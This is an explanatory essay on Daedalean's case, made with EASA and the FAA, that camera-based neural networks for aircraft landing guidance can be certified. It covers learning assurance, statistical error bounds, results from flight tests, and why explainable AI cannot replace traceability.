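# Daedalean's case that neural networks can be certified for safety-critical use

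## Why were neural networks thought impossible to certify, and what was Daedalean's first answer?

Daedalean, a company in Zürich, builds camera-based instruments for aircraft. One spots other traffic, another works out the aircraft's position from the terrain below, and a third guides the aircraft towards a runway. They all rely on neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A safety-critical instrument needs certification, a regulator's formal finding that it meets the safety rules. The regulator is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. As late as 2023, according to Mobility Engineering's *The Future of Avionics*, no aviation regulator had certified a machine-learned application.

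Luuk van Dijk founded Daedalean in 2016 with Anna Chernova, a mathematical biologist and helicopter pilot. Van Dijk has a doctorate in physics, and a profile, Revolution.Aero's *Luuk van Dijk*, lists earlier engineering posts at Google Zürich and SpaceX, where his work included flight software and machine learning. By his own account, the industry's pessimism gave him time to work on the problem, because everybody "knew" that neural networks were black boxes that nobody could get certified, and others stayed away. He also had products to sell, which is a reason to keep his claims separate from regulators' findings.

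He and his staff made their case in a handful of works. The earliest is a July 2019 interview in the trade magazine Vertical, *How Daedalean plans to certify its AI-based autopilot* (Head, 2019). In March 2020 EASA and Daedalean published the first of two joint reports, "Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks" (CoDANN). The second followed in May 2021; its current edition is *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024). In 2020, between the two reports, van Dijk answered the sceptics at an online town hall, which Aviation Today wrote up. The company then tried its method on its own landing system in a project with the FAA. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) gives the results; the FAA released it in May 2022. Daedalean's eight-minute video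 *Explainable AI* (2022) came out that September. In February 2023 the company and the chipmaker Intel published a white paper on the computer hardware such systems need (Aviation Today, 2023).

The reports with regulators have less authority than they appear to. A disclaimer in the second CoDANN report rules out any expectation of future certification, and the FAA states that the landing report is not FAA policy.

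### How ordinary aircraft software gets approved

European law requires a system to safely perform its intended function under all foreseeable conditions, as paraphrased in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, a 2021 survey by Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues from Airbus and the University of Toulouse. For software, the usual way to show this is to follow DO-178C, a standard that the industry bodies RTCA and EUROCAE completed in 2011. Regulators accept DO-178C as one means of compliance but allow others, and Daedalean needed that option.

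Engineers who follow the standard work down one side of a V, breaking the system's job into high-level software requirements, then low-level requirements, then code. They then work up the other side, testing the result against each of those layers. If a requirement calls for a warning whenever the aircraft is below 500 feet with its wheels up, a reviewer can find the line of code that compares the altitude with 500, and a tester can test it at 499 and 501 feet.

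Traceability is the ability to link each piece of a program to the requirement it fulfils, and each requirement back to its code. Engineers use it to find missing functions, where no code implements a requirement, and code without a requirement, which could make the aircraft do something nobody asked for. They also measure how much of the code their tests exercised, because code that no requirement-based test reaches may not serve any requirement either.

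How much of this work a developer must do depends on how bad a failure would be. *Behind the Scenes*, Daedalean's account of its certification work, says its safety engineers start by asking how the system could fail, whether people could be harmed and whether the failure could add to the pilot's workload. The answers determine the software's design assurance level, or DAL. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, B for hazardous failures, C for major ones, D for minor ones and E for those with no effect on safety. DO-178C has 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. At level C the tests must run every statement in the code, and at level A they must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself.

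So the required level depends on how the technology is used, not on the technology itself, and a network is easiest to certify where the flight relies on it least. On an undated Daedalean roadmap, the target is level C for landing guidance that only advises the pilot, but the same function needs level B when it controls the aircraft in an emergency landing. Balduzzi and colleagues rate even the total loss of advisory landing guidance as a minor failure, because the pilot, flying by day in clear weather, can look out of the window and land.

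### What breaks when behaviour comes from data

Vidot and colleagues identify three places where this scheme fails for a learned program. The first is the requirement itself. Nobody can write down every way a runway may look in every light and weather, through every camera, so developers collect a very large number of images and assume they will complete the description. The second is traceability. The network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and no weight corresponds to a requirement. Balduzzi and colleagues, writing for Daedalean, concede that a network usually has millions of parameters that people cannot inspect or understand one by one. Third, without traceability, engineers lose their usual argument that the program contains no unintended behaviour. A network can learn unwanted behaviour from mislabelled images or a skewed collection, and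 engineers cannot find it by reading the code.

Measuring code coverage does not help either. The software that runs a network is compact and repetitive, mostly multiplication and addition, and processing a single image can exercise nearly all of it. This software can satisfy DO-178C in the ordinary way, but the weights, which determine the network's behaviour, would remain unexamined.

In its first roadmap for artificial intelligence, EASA (2020) concluded that learned components need a "brand new" kind of design assurance. Van Dijk had put the same point more mildly the year before, when he told Head that existing processes should stay mostly unchanged, with a new means of compliance only for the subsystem that contains the network. When Balduzzi and colleagues went through DO-178C stage by stage, they found that the review of high-level requirements, version control, quality assurance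 and liaison with the authority could stay as they were. Most of the additions are in design, code and testing, where developers must also produce datasets, a design document for the network, and an analysis of whether the test data cover the conditions of flight.

### The W-shaped process

The first CoDANN report combined those additions into a W-shaped development cycle. It kept the two outer strokes of the V, where engineers set requirements and finally verify them, and added a second dip between them for data and training. The cycle is meant to provide learning assurance, which extends design assurance to the data and training that produce a network. Together, the steps support the inference that performance measured during development will hold in operation, and each rules out one way that inference could fail. Cima and colleagues summarise the steps, and Balduzzi and colleagues detail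 what engineers must show at each one.

**Data management** comes first. The team must define the operating domain (the conditions in which the system is meant to work) and show that its data represent it. For the landing system, these conditions included daylight with the sun more than 5 degrees above the horizon, visibility of at least 4 kilometres, and a marked, hard-surfaced runway between 0.3 and 2 nautical miles away. The team must keep labelling errors small and split the data into a training set, a validation set for comparing candidate networks, and a test set that the developers do not see. Ideally, a different team builds the test set from the written requirements alone, which also shows whether the requirements are clear enough for two groups to read them the same way. The team must also provide a method for recognising inputs from outside the domain.

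In **learning process management**, before any training, the developers choose the measures of success, their target values, the types of network to try and the training equipment. They must derive the targets from what the whole system has to achieve. Setting the targets in advance stops anyone from adjusting them to fit the results.

**Model training** means repeatedly training and comparing networks until one is chosen. The record must let someone else repeat the process, and it must show that no test data leaked into training or validation, that the measures stayed the same throughout, and that each experiment had a stated purpose.

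The middle peak of the W is **learning process verification**, when the team evaluates the chosen network on the test set. The team checks that the network's accuracy holds up on unseen data (generalization), looks for patterns in its worst errors, and studies how small disturbances in the image affect its output.

**Model implementation** then moves the network from the development computers to hardware suitable for an aircraft. Engineers may round its weights to fewer digits or prune connections to make it run faster, so the program on the aircraft can differ from the one they tested. **Inference model verification and integration** therefore repeats the checks on the final hardware. The network must still be accurate, produce its output in time and fit in the available memory, and the surrounding conventional software must be able to handle the remaining errors.

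The last added step, **independent data and learning verification**, is an audit. Reviewers confirm that the test set played no part in training, that the data match the requirements, and that any differences between the trained network and the one used in flight are explained. The process then rejoins the ordinary V-shaped development cycle.

When EASA announced the first report, it called the W-shaped cycle a "key enabler" for certification and added that the project had relied on certain assumptions and one specific use case. Daedalean went further in its press release, reprinted in Airscope's *EASA and Daedalean Created Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020), saying the analyses showed that guaranteeing safety for neural networks was feasible. In the same release, David Haber, then Daedalean's head of machine learning, acknowledged that full certification needed more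 work. A year later, EASA (2021) also used the word "feasible" for what the first project had shown, and it drew on both reports for its first draft guidance on systems that assist a human.

Daedalean's trial with the FAA was the first to take the process as far as flight tests, with eighteen approaches over two flights in Florida in March 2021. But at the most important step, learning process verification, Balduzzi and colleagues had collected no separate test set, so they used the validation set, which had already helped them choose the network. The flight software ran on development hardware and was not meant to satisfy DO-178C. The researchers acknowledge these limits and explain that the system was still in its design phase. The trial is decent evidence that engineers can follow the process, but much weaker evidence that the process delivers the guarantee.

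### Van Dijk's replies to the "black box" objection

Daedalean's answer was partly a process and partly an argument against the objection itself, which van Dijk thought treated several separate worries as one.

He started with determinism, telling Head it is a "basic misconception" that such systems are necessarily non-deterministic. Daedalean trains its networks on the ground and then freezes them, so the weights no longer change and the same image always gives the same output. He ruled out a network that keeps adapting once the aircraft is in service, because nobody could prove how it would behave. At the town hall he called non-determinism "a bit of a red herring". In his view, the randomness is in the world, in the weather, the light and whatever else turns up in front of the camera. A developer has to show that the data from the lab represent the world well enough.

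The misconception appeared in the founding aims of the joint SAE and EUROCAE committee on artificial intelligence in aviation, a body of more than five hundred members. Balduzzi and colleagues quote those aims as attributing "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to these systems. EASA agreed with van Dijk that a network with fixed weights is deterministic in the mathematical sense, and it considered learning in operation incompatible with current certification. But the agency still saw a problem, which it called unpredictability. The output for a new image depends on how that image relates to the training data, so it can still be unexpected, and a change too small for a person to notice may alter it. No two approaches to a runway produce exactly the same image, so a guarantee that identical images give identical outputs covers very little of what happens in flight. Fixing the weights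 is still useful, because test results then apply to the network that flies and investigators can replay a failure.

Hardware can also be non-deterministic. Processor cores that share memory can delay one another unpredictably, and Mobility Engineering notes that developers may have to disable up to three cores of a four-core chip to get it certified. The Intel white paper dealt with this problem. It affects conventional software too, so it is an objection to multicore processors more than to neural networks.

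Van Dijk next divided the problem into smaller tasks. Daedalean never proposed to certify a general artificial pilot in one piece. He and Chernova took the list of tasks a candidate must perform for a commercial helicopter licence, estimated that 30 to 40 percent of them depend on the pilot's eyes, and began with those. At the town hall he spoke of "well-defined subtasks of the art of flying", such as seeing other aircraft or recognising a runway. The landing system is itself divided into parts, so engineers can examine what happens if each one fails. One network finds the runway in the image and a second extracts its geometry. Conventional software turns the geometry into a position and smooths it over time, and a monitor checks that the image resembles what the network was trained for.

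The task is "well-defined" in the sense that a person can say whether a given answer is right, which is enough to score a network. That does not mean anyone can specify the task completely, which was the difficulty Vidot and colleagues raised. Van Dijk, for example, imagined a system that sees the burning wreck of an earlier aircraft on the runway and breaks off the landing, but the list of things that might block a runway is endless. The system in the FAA report was much more limited. Its functions were to detect a runway, give guidance towards it and monitor itself.

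In his boldest reply, van Dijk applied the objection to conventional software. He said that nothing in the DO-178C process guarantees that a system will fail no more than once in 10⁷ hours of flight. (Aviation Today printed "107 hours", evidently a lost superscript.) Ten million hours is more than 1,100 years of continuous flying. Engineers can estimate a failure rate for a pump or a sensor from wear and service records. Software doesn't wear out but fails in situations that its developers handled wrongly, and regulators accept a rigorous process instead of a failure rate. Van Dijk was right that this makes software an exception among the parts of an aircraft.

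Van Dijk's reply shows that the lack of a failure rate cannot by itself justify refusing certification, since regulators routinely approve software without one. But it does not provide the missing guarantee for networks. Conventional software still has traceability, reviewed code, and methods refined over decades of practice, while networks lack traceability as well as a failure rate. Van Dijk also made the more ambitious claim that this harder class of systems could reach a higher level of safety, "provided we do it right". Developers have to measure a network's errors, so they might end up with a failure rate, which conventional software lacks. That would be an advantage if the rate held in flight.

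He still argued against leniency. In 2019 he said that people who are told to trust their lives to a system "have a right to demand proof", and that the economic promise of air taxis did not justify regulatory shortcuts. At the town hall he warned that the first accident would have massive repercussions for the industry, and he rejected the attitude that the "old regulator should step aside". His position was principled, but it was also commercially convenient, because a demanding regulator favours the company that has spent years learning how to satisfy it.

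## How can statistics replace line-by-line verification?

To replace reading a network's code, Daedalean proposes to measure how often the network is wrong on a sample of images, and then prove that the result will hold for images nobody has collected yet. In slides from November 2020, EASA called this guarantee "crucial" to learning assurance. The first CoDANN report set out the argument, which Balduzzi and colleagues restate and apply to the landing system.

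### From a sample to a guarantee

Suppose an output counts as wrong when it misplaces the runway by more than an agreed amount. The measured error is the share of wrong outputs on images engineers have collected and labelled. The expected error is the share of wrong outputs over every image the system could receive, with common images weighted more heavily than rare ones. Engineers can calculate the measured error, but safety depends on the expected error.

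Engineers begin by defining the operating domain. They list the permitted conditions and settle how often each occurs, because an average over all flights depends on whether one approach in ten is hazy or one in a thousand. Next they draw a sample that covers all these conditions and matches their frequencies. Then they bound the generalization gap, the difference between the network's error on the data used to build it and its expected error on new data from the same source. Because data in service may come from a different source, they must finally measure the domain gap between the development data and the data the network receives in service. Cima and colleagues call the match between the two an "essential prerequisite" for guaranteeing performance on unseen data.

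Only the bound on the generalization gap rests on theorems. The other steps depend on engineering judgment, and most of the trouble is there.

### How many images a guarantee takes

If one finished network is tested on n images drawn independently from the operating domain, the chance that its measured and expected error differ by more than e is at most 2exp(−2ne²). This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability. For a margin of one percentage point (e = 0.01) at 99.9 percent confidence, this bound must be at most 0.001, so n must be at least ln(2,000)/0.0002, or about 38,000 images.

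The formula does not include the number of weights or anything else about the inside of the network. Given a fair sample, an inspector can therefore put a limit on the error of a program that nobody understands, which is Daedalean's best reply to the "black box" objection.

The formula applies only to a network chosen before anyone looked at the test images. If a team tries 100 networks on the same images and keeps the best, that network may have scored well by chance. The team has to multiply the chance of a misleading result by 100, which raises the number of test images required to about 61,000. Cima and colleagues correct a misleading passage on this point in the first CoDANN report and warn that any evaluation of several networks on the test set needs careful control.

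Training is the same kind of selection on an enormous scale. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, and the training algorithm picks one of them using the training images. With a million training images, a bound that covers every setting gives a gap of √(32,000,000 × ln 2 / 2,000,000), or about 3.3. Since the error cannot exceed 1, a network that failed on every new image would still satisfy this bound. Reducing the gap to 0.01 would take about 110 billion images. Each of the four networks that together estimate the runway's geometry in Daedalean's system has about 2.25 million weights, so its bound would be even looser.

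Researchers have found tighter bounds by taking into account how far a trained network can be compressed, or how well it tolerates changes to its weights, but these bounds are still weak. Balduzzi and colleagues cite one for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, that guarantees an accuracy of just over 5 percent for a network whose measured accuracy was 65 percent. They therefore recommend measuring performance on a large evaluation dataset and using the theoretical bounds mainly to detect networks that have memorised their training data. Critics are right that bounds calculated from training are too loose for large networks. Their objection does not apply to a bound calculated from a fresh test set, but the whole argument then depends on that set.

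### What the FAA study measured

The landing system takes six pictures a second. Its second network receives a 128-by-128-pixel crop and estimates six quantities that determine the aircraft's position relative to the runway, with an uncertainty for each. Balduzzi and colleagues concentrate on this network, which extracts the runway's geometry. They had more than 200,000 real images from 14 airports and more than 30,000 synthetic ones. A trained person took about 20 seconds to label each real image. About 85 percent of the images went into training, where cropping, rotation and brightness changes turned them into roughly 100 million examples.

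The validation sets held about 2,000 images each. Some contained random frames from flights used in training, others contained whole approaches that the team had left out of training, and one contained runways that were not in the training data. The table gives results from partway through training for the height of the vanishing point in the image. The vanishing point is where the edges of the runway would meet if extended. If the network estimated its uncertainty correctly, about 68 percent of errors would fall within one predicted standard deviation.

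| Validation images | Median error (pixels) | 95th-percentile error (pixels) | Errors within one stated standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random frames from training flights | 1.6 | 16.8 | 73% |
| Left-out approaches, Florida | 1.3 | 6.4 | 54% |
| Left-out approaches, Brno | 6.2 | 52.8 | 23% |
| Left-out runways | 16.8 | 292.4 | 23% |

The network's median error was about ten times as large on runways it had not been trained on as on the familiar frames, and its estimates of that error were far too low. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the network had memorised some features of the training runways and needs more data, a simpler design or more varied training images.

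Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the samples are independent, but the 200,000 images come from only 14 airports. If the claim is that the system works at any airport, n is closer to 14 than to 200,000. With n = 14, the inequality gives a margin of 0.52 at 99.9 percent confidence.

The bounds in the study look much tighter. Balduzzi and colleagues divide each error by the network's estimate of its uncertainty, assume that the results follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and calculate that the true average lies within about 0.03 of the measured one for all six quantities. The chance that an unrepresentative test set has made this calculation wrong is one in ten million. This figure is not a failure rate per hour of flight.

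The calculation also assumes a test set of a million images, which nobody collected, and that its errors would match those on the validation images. Balduzzi and colleagues call this optimistic. They left out one runway because its errors were clearly biased. With the roughly 12,000 validation images they had, the same formula gives a margin about nine times as wide. They estimate that collecting a million images would take 46 hours of flying with a runway in view, and that labeling them would take 20 annotators about six weeks. An aviation company could afford this, so the missing test set is a gap in this study more than a flaw in the method.

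The bounds cover the average and the spread of the errors, but accidents come from extreme errors. To estimate those, engineers have to assume that the errors follow a normal distribution, and the study's plots depart from that distribution mostly at the extremes.

### Is the sample representative?

Balduzzi and colleagues checked the coverage of their data by dividing each of three position parameters into ten intervals, which makes 1,000 boxes. Their data covered about 700 of them. The empty boxes correspond to dangerous positions, such as a steep approach from far to one side, which pilots will not fly just to collect pictures. The data also included few pictures taken in bad weather and none with desert backgrounds or runways wider than 50 metres.

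Three parameters are very few. The study lists six for the aircraft's position and orientation alone, and dividing each into ten intervals makes a million boxes. Even if each of the 200,000 real images landed in a different box, four-fifths of the boxes would be empty. Matching the frequency of each condition is even harder, and the researchers left that for a full-scale analysis.

Critics also object that people describe an operating domain in human terms, such as visibility, sun angle and season, while a network may react to something nobody thought to list. Balduzzi and colleagues accept that explicit parameters can miss such things. During test flights, the system briefly tracked a river between airports because its two bridges made it resemble a runway with its two ends. No limit on weather or altitude would have singled out that river. The researchers suggest running learning algorithms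 on large collections of unlabelled images to find a better description of the domain. They concede that this description would be harder to interpret, so some of the opacity would return in the definition of the domain.

Regulators and researchers have not solved the problem of showing that a dataset is complete and representative. Slides on EASA's project on approving machine-learning applications say that developers often don't address these properties and that tools for checking them are lacking. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) still lists defining the operating domain and tracing it through to the network among the key challenges. This is the weakest step in the argument, because a bound on the error is only as reliable as the sample used to calculate it.

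Flight tests show the domain gap most directly. In Florida, the team mounted its camera under the wing of a Cessna 182 and flew the system in front of FAA observers. On the first approach to a runway included in the network's training data, the guidance stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track for most of the way. At Vero Beach, which was not in the training data, the system worked on two approaches of the first flight but gave no guidance on two others because a parallel runway came into view first. On the second flight, at dusk, it gave useful guidance on a runway barely visible in the camera image, but FAA pilots reported that it had failed to detect a runway they could see. A wrong runway width in the database also distorted the system's estimates of distance and height.

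The flights were a useful demonstration and revealed faults that the datasets had not. AVweb (2022), introducing Daedalean's press release, summed them up as showing "robust performance", but there were only eighteen approaches. Even if all of them had gone perfectly, engineers could have ruled out only failure rates above about 15 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

### Rare failures

That calculation requires a very large number of flight hours at the low failure rates needed in aviation. If failures occur at random at a rate r per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is exp(−rT). To rule out a rate above r with 95 percent confidence, this chance must be at most 0.05, so T must be at least 3/r. For one failure in 10 million hours, the figure van Dijk used, engineers need about 30 million hours of flight without a failure. A thousand aircraft each flying 1,000 hours a year would take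 30 years to accumulate those hours, and engineers would have to start the count again if they retrained the network.

Testing on stored images does not solve this problem. At six pictures a second, 10 million hours of flight produce 216 billion images. A test set of 38,000 images can show that a network is wrong on about 1 percent of images, give or take a percentage point, but at that error rate the network would make more than 200 errors an hour.

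Daedalean argues that the network can misread a single image without causing a failure. The network acts as a noisy sensor, and the rest of the system has to keep its errors from reaching the controls. The company needs to prove only a modest error rate for each image, which it can combine with tracking over time, detection of unfamiliar inputs and other sensors.

Tracking seems to gain the most. The landing system's tracker, which is conventional software, drops a runway only after the network misses it in a set number of consecutive pictures. Balduzzi and colleagues calculate the effect for a network that misses the runway in one picture out of ten. If the tracker drops the runway after five misses in a row, the chance of losing it over five minutes is 1.6 percent. Raising the limit to ten reduces the chance to about one in six million.

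These figures hold only if each miss is independent of the last. Successive video frames are nearly identical, so whatever hid the runway in one is probably still there in the next. Balduzzi and colleagues measured the geometry network's errors and found that two errors had to be about three seconds, or 18 frames, apart to count as unrelated. Ten frames span less than two seconds, so misses within them can't be treated as independent.

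Suppose, as an extreme case, that the detector still missed one picture in ten, but its misses came in solid three-second blocks. Five minutes contain 100 such blocks, so the tracker would almost certainly lose the runway at least once. Assuming independent misses, the calculated chance was one in six million. The real figure lies somewhere in between, and the study does not measure it for the detector. Balduzzi and colleagues say that a complete assessment would have to include the correlations.

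The same weakness affects the filter that smooths the final position. The filter combines each new estimate with a prediction of the aircraft's movement, and it removed most of the noise in simulations of two approaches. But the simulations gave each picture an independent error. Averaging cannot remove an error that all the pictures share, such as the bias on unfamiliar runways. The tracker also cannot reject an object that keeps looking like a runway, so Balduzzi and colleagues rely on better training data to deal with such objects.

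### Unfamiliar inputs and other sensors

Correlated errors do less harm if the system can detect when its output is unreliable. Daedalean planned two kinds of monitor. One uses conventional software to check the aircraft's rough position and the image's brightness, contrast and sharpness. The other uses the uncertainty of the four geometry networks, which have the same design but start training from different random weights. The networks should roughly agree on familiar images, so strong disagreement suggests that an image is unlike anything in the training data. The system rejects an image when the networks' combined uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

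In a test against false runway detections collected in flight, the chosen threshold kept about 96 percent of the genuine runway images, and 98.6 percent of the images it kept were genuine. This is a good result for one kind of unfamiliar input, but the researchers chose the threshold from the same results, and a fog bank or a damaged lens may not produce the same disagreement. The interim figures for unseen runways are also a reason for caution, because the networks' actual errors were often much larger than their estimated errors.

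The team flew in Florida without the monitors because they were not finished in time. The study's appendix records two approaches on the second flight in which the system locked on to something outside the runway and gave erroneous guidance. According to Balduzzi and colleagues, the later version easily recognises the situation and withholds guidance. In their hazard analysis, undetected wrong guidance is a major failure if a pilot is looking out of the window and a catastrophic one if the aircraft is landing itself.

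For autonomous use, Daedalean requires an independent system to cross-check the guidance. This is the most convincing part of its reply because it makes the testing feasible. Suppose the camera system gives wrong guidance once in 10,000 hours, and an independent check misses one such error in 1,000. Both then fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers could support the camera's rate with about 30,000 trouble-free hours, and the check's rate with about 3,000 staged errors, all of them caught. A camera and a satellite receiver work well together because fog affects only the camera and jamming affects only the receiver. But multiplying the rates is valid only if the two systems fail independently. Engineers have to argue for that from the design, because establishing the rate of double failures by observation would take about 30 million hours.

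### Other ways to verify a network

One alternative to Daedalean's bounds is a statistical verifier, which runs a finished network on many sampled inputs and calculates how confident engineers can be that it meets a stated requirement. It works on any type of model and can test a specific property, such as whether an aircraft stays within a safe corridor during landing. Like those bounds, it needs a representative sample, so it doesn't solve the problem of the operating domain.

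Runtime uncertainty checks replace one average error rate with an estimate for each input. They suit a landing system, which can hand back control only when the image is bad. Engineers then have to show that the uncertainty estimates are reliable, especially for unfamiliar inputs, where Daedalean's network did worst.

Engineers can check a network exhaustively, without sampling, if it takes only a few numbers as input, each with a limited set of values. They run every combination and compare each output with the requirement. This gives a stronger result than any statistical bound, because it finds even rare failures. There are too many possible images to check this way. With three colours and 256 levels of each, the number of possible crops of 128 by 128 pixels has more than 118,000 digits. Nearly all of these crops are meaningless noise, but engineers have no written rule for picking out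 the ones that show runways.

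## Why does Daedalean say that explaining a network does not certify it?

Engineers cannot write down a rule for recognising a runway, but a trained network has learned to recognise one. If engineers could extract what the network has learned in a form people understand, they might be able to review it as they review code. That is the appeal of explainable AI, a family of techniques meant to show why a network gave a particular output. In 2019 van Dijk used the idea to defend Daedalean's networks, but by 2022 the company was warning against it.

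### From defence to warning

Van Dijk told Head that Daedalean had "tools to look at what goes on inside the neural net", which let its engineers make testable predictions about how a network would behave in critical situations. He admitted that the explanations were not always straightforward, but said researchers had made progress in understanding why convolutional networks, the kind used for images, do what they do. Head presented Daedalean as avoiding the "black box" problem by choosing a kind of AI that people could explain over the most advanced kinds.

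In the description of the 2022 video *Explainable AI: Beware What You Wish For*, Daedalean asks whether explainable AI could provide a way to apply DO-178C to neural networks, and answers "We think not". The company proposes instead to demonstrate generalization and quantify the domain gap.

The two positions are compatible. Engineers still have to test a prediction about a network, and the test provides the evidence. In the 2019 interview, van Dijk already expected the network to need a new means of compliance, so he was not proposing to satisfy DO-178C with explanations.

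His earlier remarks do sound more confident than the usual tools justify. Cima and colleagues, several of whom worked for Daedalean, surveyed those tools for the second CoDANN report. One technique displays a network's filters, the small grids of weights it passes over an image, as pictures. Filters that look like noise suggest that the network needs more training, but tidy filters don't show that it has had enough. A single layer can also contain hundreds of filters. Another technique generates an image that maximizes the network's score for "helicopter". Different settings can produce quite different images, and researchers tend to publish the ones that are easiest to interpret. Cima and colleagues consider both techniques useful as sanity checks but doubt that either makes a network much more transparent.

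### Why an explanation is not a trace

The warning in the video's title is about traceability, which links code to requirements. Explanations of a network's output instead link that output to the parts of the image that influenced it. A reviewer can check the 500-foot threshold in the wheels warning against its requirement, but a picture highlighting the influential parts of an image contains no equivalent to check. It also doesn't rule out other, unwanted behaviour in the weights.

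There may also be a dilemma behind the words "what you wish for". If engineers could trace everything a network does to explicit rules, they could program those rules and would not need the network. If they can trace only some of it, they still lack the traceability that DO-178C relies on. Daedalean's description of the video does not make this argument, and the closest statements from the company and its partners are assumptions about what is feasible. In *Airworthy AI; challenges of certification*, Van Dijk (2018) described deep neural networks as "the only feasible option we have today" for full autonomy. Cima and colleagues leave transparent models out of their survey because they assume these could not perform well enough.

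That is a reasonable assumption for spotting distant aircraft in photographs, but it may not hold for every task. Cynthia Rudin of Duke University, whose work Cima and colleagues describe, argues for transparent models wherever the stakes are high, and her group has built classifiers from a manageable number of if-then rules. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA said that aviation's safety standards were pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. If such a system performs well enough, the dilemma is a good reason to use it. Partial explanations may still be useful to people who keep the network, and the dilemma doesn't count against them.

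### Who needs an explanation

When EASA and Daedalean began their second project in 2020, Vertical reported that they aimed to define in practical terms what "explainable" means for a network. They started from EASA's draft definition, the capability to give people "understandable and relevant information" on how an application reaches its results. Cima and colleagues point out that people would still have to agree on what "understandable" means. They therefore classify explanations by what they explain (the whole system or a single output), who receives them, and how much time and expertise that person needs to follow them.

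A pilot has only seconds to interpret an explanation and is not a machine-learning specialist. For a traffic display, Cima and colleagues suggest an enlarged picture of what the network has detected, so that the pilot can see whether it is an aircraft. Developers can use more detailed explanations to find systematic errors, regulators can examine such explanations during certification, and accident investigators can use them to study a particular failure.

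Cima and colleagues argue that, for the system as a whole, learning assurance is itself the explanation, because a pilot can inspect the data and a specialist can follow the statistics. They call it "a mathematical proof of the correctness of the system". That is too strong, since the statistics only bound an error rate, and only if the sample is fair. They also treat evidence that a network works as if it were an explanation of how it works.

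Their comparison with people is more persuasive. The brain is also a black box for most complex decisions, yet people hold safety-critical jobs after training. By this standard, regulators do not always need to understand the mechanism. Cima and colleagues acknowledge, however, that people have a very long record of coping with situations outside their training, or at least of explaining their reasoning, whereas networks have no such record.

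### What a heat map can reveal

A heat map, or saliency map, marks the parts of an image that most affected the network's output. One way to make one is to slide a plain rectangle over the image and record how far the network's score falls at each position. Cima and colleagues illustrate this method with an image of a helicopter.

A runway detector might give a picture a score of 98 percent. When the rectangle covers the runway markings, the score drops to 30 percent, and when it covers the fields nearby, the score hardly changes. The map is bright over the runway, as an engineer would hope. In another picture, covering the runway makes little difference, but covering the taxiway beside it reduces the score to 40 percent. The network seems to have learned to associate runways with taxiways. The engineer can collect pictures of runways without taxiways, test the network on them and retrain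 it if necessary.

Suppose the engineer examines maps for 300 randomly chosen pictures and finds them all plausible. The same calculation used for flights without a failure gives 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1 percent of such pictures would produce an implausible map. To get from this to a limit on wrong answers, the engineer must also know how often the network is wrong when its map looks plausible. Finding that out means comparing the network's outputs with the correct answers on a fair sample, and anyone who has done that can calculate the error rate without the maps.

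A network can also use the right part of an image and still be wrong. It might rely on the edges of the runway but get their angle wrong, and so miscalculate the aircraft's position. Cima and colleagues reproduce an example from Rudin in which one photograph of a husky has two maps, one for the label "husky" and one for the label "flute". Both highlight the dog, and the map for "flute" looks about as reasonable as the map for "husky".

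Missed objects are even harder to explain. An enlarged picture of an aircraft can confirm a detection, but no equally simple evidence shows that an empty patch of sky is empty. For a traffic detector, missing an aircraft may be more dangerous than a false detection.

Some maps do not show what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), whose experiments Cima and colleagues summarise, compared maps from trained networks with maps from untrained networks and from networks trained on shuffled labels. The maps should differ if the method reflects what a network has learned. Two widely used methods passed, but another, guided backpropagation, failed. Cima and colleagues therefore want developers to set requirements for a map before choosing a method, because otherwise people may pick whichever map confirms what they already believe.

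### Faults that a test set can hide

The case for explanations is strongest on the choice of data, where Daedalean's statistics are weakest. Cima and colleagues describe a classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues trained to distinguish dogs from wolves. A heat map showed that it wrongly relied on snow in the background.

Ordinary testing can miss this. Suppose that 95 percent of the wolf pictures contain snow and 95 percent of the dog pictures do not. If the training and test sets both come from this collection, a program that only detects snow will be right 95 percent of the time on each. Testing it on a million more pictures from the collection would make that estimate more precise, but it would not reveal that the program calls every wolf a dog when there is no snow.

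Cima and colleagues reply that such a collection already breaks the rules of learning assurance. Their example, which they call folklore, is a tank detector that had learned only to tell the time of day. If the developers had required pictures with and without tanks at every hour, the shortcut would not have worked. The reply is correct, but such a requirement depends on someone thinking of the time of day, or the snow, in advance. Daedalean's system mistook a river for a runway, which shows how hard that is.

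Cima and colleagues accept the point and use explanations in the W-shaped process, at the final audit of data and learning or earlier. They compare explanations to tests for a suspected mismatch between how a network uses its data and the operating domain. For example, one of Daedalean's detectors mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. The developers had trained it on pictures of the Robinson R66, whose rotor sits on a part with a similar triangular shape. Looking for other images that activate the network in the same way can help engineers decide whether such an error is systematic and which pictures to add.

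An explanation cannot supply an error rate, but it can give engineers reason to distrust one they have measured, since a suspicious map is evidence of a problem. A reassuring map is much weaker evidence that the network has no problem, because the next picture may trigger a shortcut that nobody has seen.

### What EASA requires

EASA's 2024 concept paper keeps explainability as a separate requirement. EASA calls it a key property of any safety-related AI system and has expanded the definition, so explanations must now also be reliable, suitably detailed and available at the right time. EASA agrees with Daedalean that learning assurance comes first, because explanation is "impractical" without confidence in how the system performs. But it does not accept learning assurance as a complete explanation, because the W-shaped process may not make the inside of a complex network transparent enough.

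The paper sets nine objectives for developers, regulators and investigators:

| Objectives | What the applicant must do |
| --- | --- |
| EXP-01 to EXP-03 | Identify who needs explanations besides the end users, what they need them for, and which methods will provide them |
| EXP-04 | Give an indication of confidence with the network's output |
| EXP-05 to EXP-07 | Monitor whether inputs stay within the operating domain, outputs within their performance limits and confidence within its specified level |
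| EXP-08 and EXP-09 | Record the results of this monitoring and the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards |

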